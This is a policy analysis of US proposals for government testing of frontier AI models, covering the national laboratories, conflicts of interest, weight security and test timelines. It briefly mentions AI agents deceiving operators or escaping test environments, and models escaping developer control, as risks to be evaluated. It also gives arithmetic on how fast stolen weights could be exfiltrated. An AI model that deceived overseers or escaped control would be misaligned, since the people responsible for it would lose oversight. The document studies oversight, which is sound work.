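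CAISI+ would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, research AI reliability and security, and warn the President about emergencies. Its director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks. The argument for CAISI+ is that governments need independent assessments on national security, and that companies' reports about themselves aren't a good substitute.

In its first six months, the center would use NIST's ties with the national laboratories to borrow their classified computers for its most sensitive tests. Meanwhile, it would plan its own facility, disconnected from outside networks and secure enough to keep out a hostile state's hackers. Once the facility was ready, the laboratories' computers would handle the less sensitive work.

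The facility wouldn't need to be large, since the memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta used 16,000, about 31 times the higher figure, to train one of its Llama models. Security would be the hard part, because the center would hold companies' model weights and might also hold questions about nuclear weapons, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. If nobody could build a secure enough facility in time, the center couldn't safely hold the weights and could do much less testing.

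A critic could reasonably object that a second facility for nuclear weapons questions would duplicate what NNSA already has. Commerce would need approval to store Restricted Data and people with the right clearances to use it, and most of the experts would still work at the weapons laboratories. The memo's answer is mainly about cost. A standard DOE supercomputing facility costs $400 million to $600 million to build, more than CAISI+ would need to get started, and the center could expand in stages. That doesn't really address the duplication. It would make more sense for the new facility to focus on cyber and biological tests and leave the nuclear ones with NNSA.

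In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is less than a third of the lowest running cost in the federation's memo, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

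Obernolte called $20 million insufficient for everything the center would have to do. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee gave the center more work, however. One amendment requires it to study trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and another provides for standards for AI agents, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. If the work grows faster than the budget, the center will depend more on DOE's laboratories.

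### A new laboratory for Commerce

A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, proposes that the Department of Commerce sponsor its own laboratory. The National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), as are 16 of the 17 national laboratories. It would develop ways to evaluate models, look for security risks, and advise Commerce on export controls and international standards.

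The main argument is about hiring. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the limit for most government employees, and senior researchers earn five times the limit or more. A contractor that runs an FFRDC can hire faster than an agency and pay more. It probably couldn't match the companies' highest salaries, but the federation expects some researchers to accept less in return for public service and the freedom to publish. (Classified work would weaken that attraction, since staff couldn't publish the parts that involved secrets.)

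According to the memo, a prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up.

Commerce would first have to show that existing organizations can't do the work. This is a substantive requirement, since twelve agencies already sponsor 42 FFRDCs, by Gallo's count. The federation points out that the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley aims to speed up scientific discovery, and that the Software Engineering Institute works for the Defense Department. This describes the laboratories' AI programs as a whole fairly well, but several laboratories now also test AI. Los Alamos has run an uplift trial, and Oak Ridge and Livermore have built systems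 for attacking models.

A better argument is that those laboratories answer to DOE. If Commerce urgently needed a Chinese model tested and DOE wanted the same people for a weapons problem, DOE would decide which came first. Commerce could set the priorities at a laboratory of its own. But it could also buy time at a DOE laboratory under a contract with guaranteed staff, which might take less than 18 months to arrange. The memo doesn't compare the costs of the two options.

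The National AI Laboratory remains a proposal. Commerce's one existing FFRDC works on cybersecurity, and the memo would keep the two separate.

### Should one agency both set and apply a threshold?

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps design the classified test of a model's hacking ability and then decides which models exceed the threshold. An October 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan Liu recommends separating these jobs. Liu argues that when one agency both writes and applies a test, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes.

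If a test counts an attack as a success only when the model completes it in one attempt, NSA could apply this rule perfectly and still underestimate a model that usually succeeds by the fifth attempt. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error is in the scoring rule.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors. The government would still make the final decision, much as it does in FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors examine cloud computing services before federal agencies use them. The memo names four candidates:

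- the National Security Engineering Center, run by the nonprofit MITRE;
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses;
- Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon.

None of the four is a DOE laboratory. Liu chose them because they have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already deal with the agencies involved. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Much of this reasoning would also apply to DOE's laboratories, because they are FFRDCs too and some have cyber expertise and classified computers.

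Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the four already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. Time could be a tighter constraint than money. The government can have a model for up to 30 days, and an assessor that received it only after NSA had finished would have very little time left, so the two would need to work in parallel.

A more serious doubt about the four centers' independence is that, while they may not depend on AI developers, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes NSA. NSA itself sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor might hesitate to tell its main funder that the funder's threshold was badly designed. A DOE laboratory would have an advantage here because its budget comes from a different department.

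An assessor also needs permission to question the test. Suppose NSA's benchmark can't detect 5% of dangerous models, and NSA misses another 5% of the rest through its own errors. It would miss nearly 10% in total. A second assessor using the same benchmark, with its own 5% error rate, would catch almost all of NSA's errors. But about 5% of the dangerous models would still get through, because the benchmark can't detect them. The second assessor would have to try tasks of its own to find those.

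Liu's case for separating the job of writing rules from the job of applying them is stronger for NSA than it would be for an ordinary regulator. Defenders of the present arrangement could answer that agencies often do both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, sets safety requirements for reactors and decides whether a reactor meets them. But its requirements are mostly public, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. NSA's threshold is classified, so an internal check has to provide some of the scrutiny that critics and judges provide elsewhere.

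Liu also wants NIST to consult NSA and CISA and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would be easier because the criteria needn't reveal the threshold. The order still leaves both original jobs with the NSA director.

### The proposals that Congress may take up next

Most of the attention in the second half of 2026 has gone to proposals that give the national laboratories no named role. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, relies on independent verification organizations to review frontier model developers, according to Saxena. Developers would also have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents.

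Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Under one idea, the Commerce Secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. The government might also be able to ask a federal court to block a release. These details come from an unnamed Senate aide and lobbyists, in a Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The auditors could presumably borrow laboratory experts, but no public text provides for this.

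Cantwell cosponsored the February testbed bill, under which testing would be voluntary. On October 7, she released a framework that would make testing compulsory. NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and third parties would test models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. The framework has no legislative text yet, and her staff still have to work out the penalties.

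A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model could design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while a third party might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division is sensible, and it would give the laboratories the work for which they are hardest to replace. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have DOE do both kinds of testing.

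Anthropic has also written a bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if it could foresee the model causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, in the near future.

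Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Nuclear weapons aren't on the list, and only Commerce could suspend a model. If NNSA found that a model could help design a nuclear bomb, that finding alone apparently wouldn't let the government stop the model's release under the bill. The omission is surprising because Anthropic is NNSA's best-known testing partner, but the company may think the risk too remote to include or expect other laws to deal with it. The list could change, since this is an early draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress.

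The November elections made compulsory testing more likely. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cantwell is now the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add more incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI that helps to build AI, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

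Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. In September Trump said existing powers were adequate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain under divided government. A testing program limited to nuclear risk might have a better chance than a general one, since it already has sponsors from both parties and wouldn't restrict what developers can release.

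### How the proposals compare

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the ATOMIC Act set thresholds for which models need testing, but not for which test results are too dangerous to accept. Anthropic's draft sets both kinds of threshold, while Cantwell would leave the standards to NIST.

| Proposal | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
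| TEST AI Act of 2025 | NIST and DOE | No | Nobody; the pilot covers AI that federal agencies use | Reviewers from government, companies and universities; Congress gets a report |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | NIST, DOE, the laboratories and partners | No | Nobody | The company and NIST see confidential material; others may get aggregated findings |
| Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 (expired) | DOE | No | Nobody | Congress, through a yearly report |
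| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | DOE, with outside assessors where feasible | Yes, for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Congress, for coverage only | The developer; Congress gets a summary |
| ATOMIC Act | DOE's laboratories, for nuclear risk | Yes, for developers that have invested at least $2 billion | Congress, for coverage only | Congress, through yearly reports |
| CAISI+ | An expanded Commerce center, at first on DOE's classified computers | No, though the White House would study whether it needs new powers | Not specified | The President in an emergency; Congress gets yearly reports |
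| National AI Laboratory | A new FFRDC for Commerce | No | Not specified | Commerce; the public sees what researchers publish |
| Liu's changes to Executive Order 14409 | FFRDCs that the Defense Department appoints | No | NSA and the other agencies, with FFRDCs checking their work | Federal officials with clearances |
| Cantwell's framework | The government and third parties | Yes | NIST | Not specified for test results; developers disclose risks to the public |
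| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Yes, for the largest developers | Congress | Commerce learns of imminent risks; developers publish reports on new models |

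## Can the laboratories be independent and secure evaluators?

Under the ATOMIC Act, the laboratories would judge models from companies they also work with. Los Alamos runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer. All five developers that have testing agreements with NIST's center are also partners in the Genesis Mission, DOE's program for using AI in science. There is no public evidence that these ties have changed a test result, but the laboratories have published so few results that the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring.

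### The partnerships

In January 2025, six months after Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their biology tests, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. Scientists at all three weapons laboratories would share it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. By August, Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers planned to study topics including how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The laboratory also said that the national laboratories were regularly using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications.

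Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. On December 18, the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, most of them technology companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. OpenAI's memorandum is only a framework for later agreements and doesn't authorize any particular project, according to *OpenAI and U.S. Department of Energy Formalize AI Collaboration*.

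Some companies made more specific offers. Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 laboratories accelerated access to its AI tools for science, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* reported that another developer, Reflection AI, signed a memorandum in May 2026 to supply its open-source platform to the same laboratories.

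In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) put its partners' commitments at more than $800 million. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*. (Anthropic contributed too, about seven months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology.)

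Companies also take part in the research. Large teams needed an industry partner to apply for a $293 million round of Genesis funding, and Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered both laboratories and universities in the first 278 awards. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that the two laboratories lead 13 Genesis projects.

### Who pays and who decides what to publish

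A developer could pay for a favorable result, but that doesn't seem to have happened in the Los Alamos biology trial. The laboratory used its own research money, OpenAI supplied models and advice, and all four authors work at Los Alamos. They reported that an OpenAI assistant described buttons that didn't exist. The laboratory's publicity went further than the data in suggesting that AI could help malicious users, which was unlikely to serve OpenAI's interests.

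A laboratory can still depend on a developer in other ways. It needs the developer's cooperation to test the next unreleased model, and its other projects may run on the developer's donated credits. Its director could worry about losing both, even if the developer never mentions them. But a laboratory that gets money to look for dangers also has a reason to find some.

Publication is harder to settle because several parties may have a say in it. Laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which each side contributes resources such as staff, equipment or intellectual property, and the company may also contribute money. DOE's standard contract clause, *Technology transfer mission* (2024), lets the partners protect commercially sensitive data from such a project against public records requests for up to five years. If Los Alamos and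 OpenAI had done that with data from July 2024, they could have kept it secret until July 2029, when few people would probably still be interested in GPT-4o.

Classification can keep results secret for much longer. Anthropic, whose model NNSA was testing, published the only figures released from the nuclear work.

### The conflict-of-interest rules

FFRDC status carries general duties, and the DOE rule *Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest* also requires the laboratories' operating contracts to include a more detailed conflict-of-interest clause and to limit the advantages that a contractor's parent company can get from running the laboratory.

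The model clause, *Organizational conflicts of interest* (2009), bars a contractor from doing advisory work on another firm's product if the contractor has been substantially involved in developing or marketing it. Running o3 to analyze plutonium data probably wouldn't count as involvement in developing the model, but helping a company train a new model on laboratory data probably would. Many cases are less clear, such as the event OpenAI organized with nine laboratories, where more than 1,000 scientists tried out frontier models and gave structured feedback meant to shape later systems. It also isn't obvious that a safety test counts as "advisory work" under the clause.

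DOE can terminate a contract if the contractor hides a conflict of interest. But DOE's contracting officer can waive the restrictions in writing if that is in the government's best interests, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish the waiver.

The rules for individuals are stricter. An employee can't have a substantial role in a CRADA if the employee or a close relative has a financial interest in the partner, or if the employee is discussing a job with someone who does. The contracting officer can make an exception for small interests. The restriction is useful because AI companies pay so well, but it applies to CRADAs, and a laboratory can test a model under another kind of agreement.

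Some of the contractors' duties are also in tension. The contract clause *Technology transfer mission* makes helping American industry compete part of a laboratory's job, and DOE grades the contractor on this every year. Berkeley Lab's contract includes the clause, according to the laboratory's *Technology Transfer*. But an agency reviewing an FFRDC should also assess whether the center has kept its objectivity and independence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016).

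These rules mostly protect the government from a biased contractor, on the assumption that the government wants an unbiased answer. But DOE leads the Genesis Mission and wants its partnerships to succeed. An official who would have to report that a partner's model is dangerous may therefore work for the department that recruited the partner, and an impartial contractor wouldn't remove that conflict of interest.

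### Why evaluators should use the models

Someone who has never used a model is likely to test it badly, because experienced users know how to word a request, which tools help, and when a confident answer is probably wrong. The Los Alamos researchers learned about the invented red buttons by watching people use the assistant next to real equipment. The procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* also encourages FFRDCs to keep their expertise current, which would be hard if their staff had to avoid the field's main products.

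Working closely with AI companies also gives the laboratories access to their models. With a model on the Venado supercomputer, cleared scientists could ask it about weapons without sending the questions to a company. Venado has 2,560 chips that each include a graphics processor, five times the higher estimate of 512 needed to evaluate frontier models.

Genesis may even produce evidence about risk as a by-product. One of the challenges that the program added in July 2026 is to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Designers who try this will find out how much a model helps an expert, which no public benchmark can measure. (They will learn less about amateurs, who don't have the designers' training or simulation codes.)

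Banning a model's users from testing it might leave almost nobody qualified to test for nuclear weapons risks. That is a good reason not to ban them, but a weaker reason to let the same people manage a partnership and decide whether the partner's model is safe. A Genesis scientist could help write the questions and try to get dangerous answers, while a group with no stake in the partnership scores the answers and writes the conclusions. Ordinary use is no substitute for red teaming, because someone who wants help with plutonium data has no reason to spend a week trying to get around the safeguards.

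Working with several developers also makes a laboratory less dependent on any one of them, but all the partners still have an interest in the public believing that frontier models are safe to use.

### Keeping weights and government data secret

Sending an unreleased model to a laboratory increases the risk that someone steals its weights. But it reduces the risk of exposing government secrets, because the laboratory does not have to send its questions to the developer.

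| Where the model runs | Risk to the developer's weights | Risk to the government's questions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | No copy leaves the company | The company could record every question |
| A cloud that several organizations share | A thief could get in through the provider or any partner's account | The same |
| A laboratory's classified network | The developer has to trust the laboratory's security and staff | The questions stay inside |

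CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, written before the Genesis Mission began, discusses both risks. It describes unreleased model weights as a valuable target for countries with less computing power than the United States. Risk evaluation makes the target more attractive, because testers often want a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A thief could copy them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second would extend that to about three months, while still letting text answers through easily. Such a limit is cheap, but it wouldn't stop an insider from walking out with a drive.

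Government data could be exposed through both the laboratories' classified networks and their unclassified systems. The classified networks have no outside connection, although CSIS warns that they aren't immune to attack. Staff use the unclassified systems to prepare data, train models and work with partners. Somebody who broke into one of these systems to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

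The government could then mistake commercial theft for spying on nuclear systems and retaliate much more harshly. CSIS points out that this might deter some thieves. But it would be odd to rely on this deterrent, since it works only because a misunderstanding would have such bad consequences.

Attackers may also bypass the laboratory and target a partner with weaker security. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has taken data using compromised cloud accounts and stolen keys (the codes that let one program log in to another). The Genesis consortium had 41 outside organizations in July 2026. If each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁴¹, or about 56%. The real probability is unknown, and many breaches would expose nothing important, but every partner with access to sensitive data adds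 to the risk.

Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires DOE to set strict cybersecurity standards for outside partners and to vet everyone who gets access, but it leaves the details to the department. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* criticizes the lack of public procedures for vetting vendors and for deciding when a derived model is classified.

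Derived models matter especially for nuclear tests. If weapons scientists fine-tune a developer's model on Restricted Data to see what a hostile state could do with the model, the new weights may retain some of the data. The laboratory probably couldn't return that copy to the developer, so the two need to agree beforehand who keeps it and when to destroy it.

CSIS recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. That makes sense for the government, but a developer who wants a thorough nuclear test then has to send its model to a laboratory. The developer would be wise to ask to inspect the laboratory's security first.

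### Months of work and a 30-day window

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that studies like theirs can take months to plan and run. By the time they published their results for o1, Los Alamos's own supercomputer had been running a newer OpenAI model, o3, for more than three months.

The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 applies to tests of hacking ability, but it is a reasonable guide to how long a developer might wait for other tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, not counting preparation or analysis. It tested models from mid-2025, and the paper came out in February 2026.

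Hurrying the design would make the results worse. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran a pilot, and their tasks were still too hard.

A laboratory could do much of the preparation before a model arrived. At Los Alamos, a review board approved the study, participants gave consent and took safety training, and a technician checked the task. With that done, a trial might just fit into 30 days, or roughly 21 working days. The Los Alamos task took three days, or six for someone who needed both attempts. A trial would need nearly 30 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a tripling of the success rate. Three batches of 20 people, at six working days each, would take 18 working days and leave about three to analyze the results. The laboratory would need 20 benches, observers for all of them, and volunteers ready to start at short notice. Even then, the trial could miss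 a smaller effect.

Faster tests exist, but they answer easier questions. Participants in Reflection AI's planning exercise, for example, had only five hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither Reflection's model nor its competitor's gives novices material help. The exercise can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group working without AI. An outside evaluator should check claims like this before release. The national laboratories have the biologists to do it, but they have also been Reflection's partners since May 2026.

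A laboratory could run automated tests and expert red teaming in the 30 days, then continue with slower trials after release. For a model with public weights, those slower trials would come too late.

### Money and staff

The clearest public figure for AI risk testing at the Department of Energy is NNSA's $28.4 million modernization award, which must also pay for other work. There is no public total for spending on AI risk evaluation across the 17 laboratories, and no count of the people who do it. The department describes adversarial testing and the Genesis Mission on the same web page but gives no budget for the testing.

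AI for science gets far more money than AI testing. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE announced $320 million in December 2025 for projects largely at the laboratories. Even if NNSA spent its whole award on testing AI, that would be less than a tenth as much. A 2025 budget law also set aside $150 million for AI models built with industry, though some of this may overlap with the December awards. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a much larger total, but more than 15 agencies contribute to it, so it isn't a budget for the laboratories.

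Genesis had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These projects will compete with risk testing for many of the same specialists. Other DOE scientists also worry about funding. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

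Thorough biology testing, with a separate trial for each new frontier model, might cost roughly $49 million a year. Active Site spent $1.9 million on its eight-week trial, during which four new frontier models came out, a rate of about 26 a year. Each trial would also need about four people for more than a year, which means over 100 staff. Testing only the models that do best on quick benchmarks would cost much less. Funding is probably easier to find than staff, since $49 million is about 2% of what the Genesis partners pledged in October, while people who can run such a trial are scarce.

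### What outsiders could check

Congress could give AI risk testing its own line in DOE's budget. Anyone could then see how much money the testers get and whether it falls after an unwelcome finding. To keep their funding separate in practice, the testers would also have to avoid using credits donated by the developer whose model they are testing.

With every evaluation, even a classified one, each laboratory could publish a short statement listing the developer, who paid for the evaluation, the laboratory's other agreements with the developer, any conflict-of-interest waivers, and who could block publication. Almost none of this would help someone build a weapon, and readers could compare it with DOE's public list of Genesis partners. The laboratory should register the test before it starts, so people can notice if a report never appears.

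Publishing the methods, as Los Alamos did for its biology trial, would expose some kinds of bias. For secret tests, DOE could check the testers by secretly giving them a model trained to reveal a particular piece of harmless but protected information, then publishing how often they found this planted weakness. A team that regularly missed it would probably miss real weaknesses.

A second evaluator is the strongest check if it tests the same version of the model and reports its results before seeing the first evaluator's. In biology, a nonprofit such as Active Site could do this. For nuclear weapons, the second team would probably have to come from another weapons laboratory. Livermore could repeat a random part of a Los Alamos test and catch ordinary mistakes, but both laboratories report to NNSA and share Venado. To catch a bias that comes from DOE itself, the second team would have to report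 to someone outside DOE, as it would under some proposals for outside assessors.

Congress or the President could extend the Genesis Mission's existing reporting requirement. DOE must report to the President every year on the program's partnerships and their results. The executive order doesn't require DOE to report whether anyone has tested the partners' models for dangerous abilities, or to make the report public.
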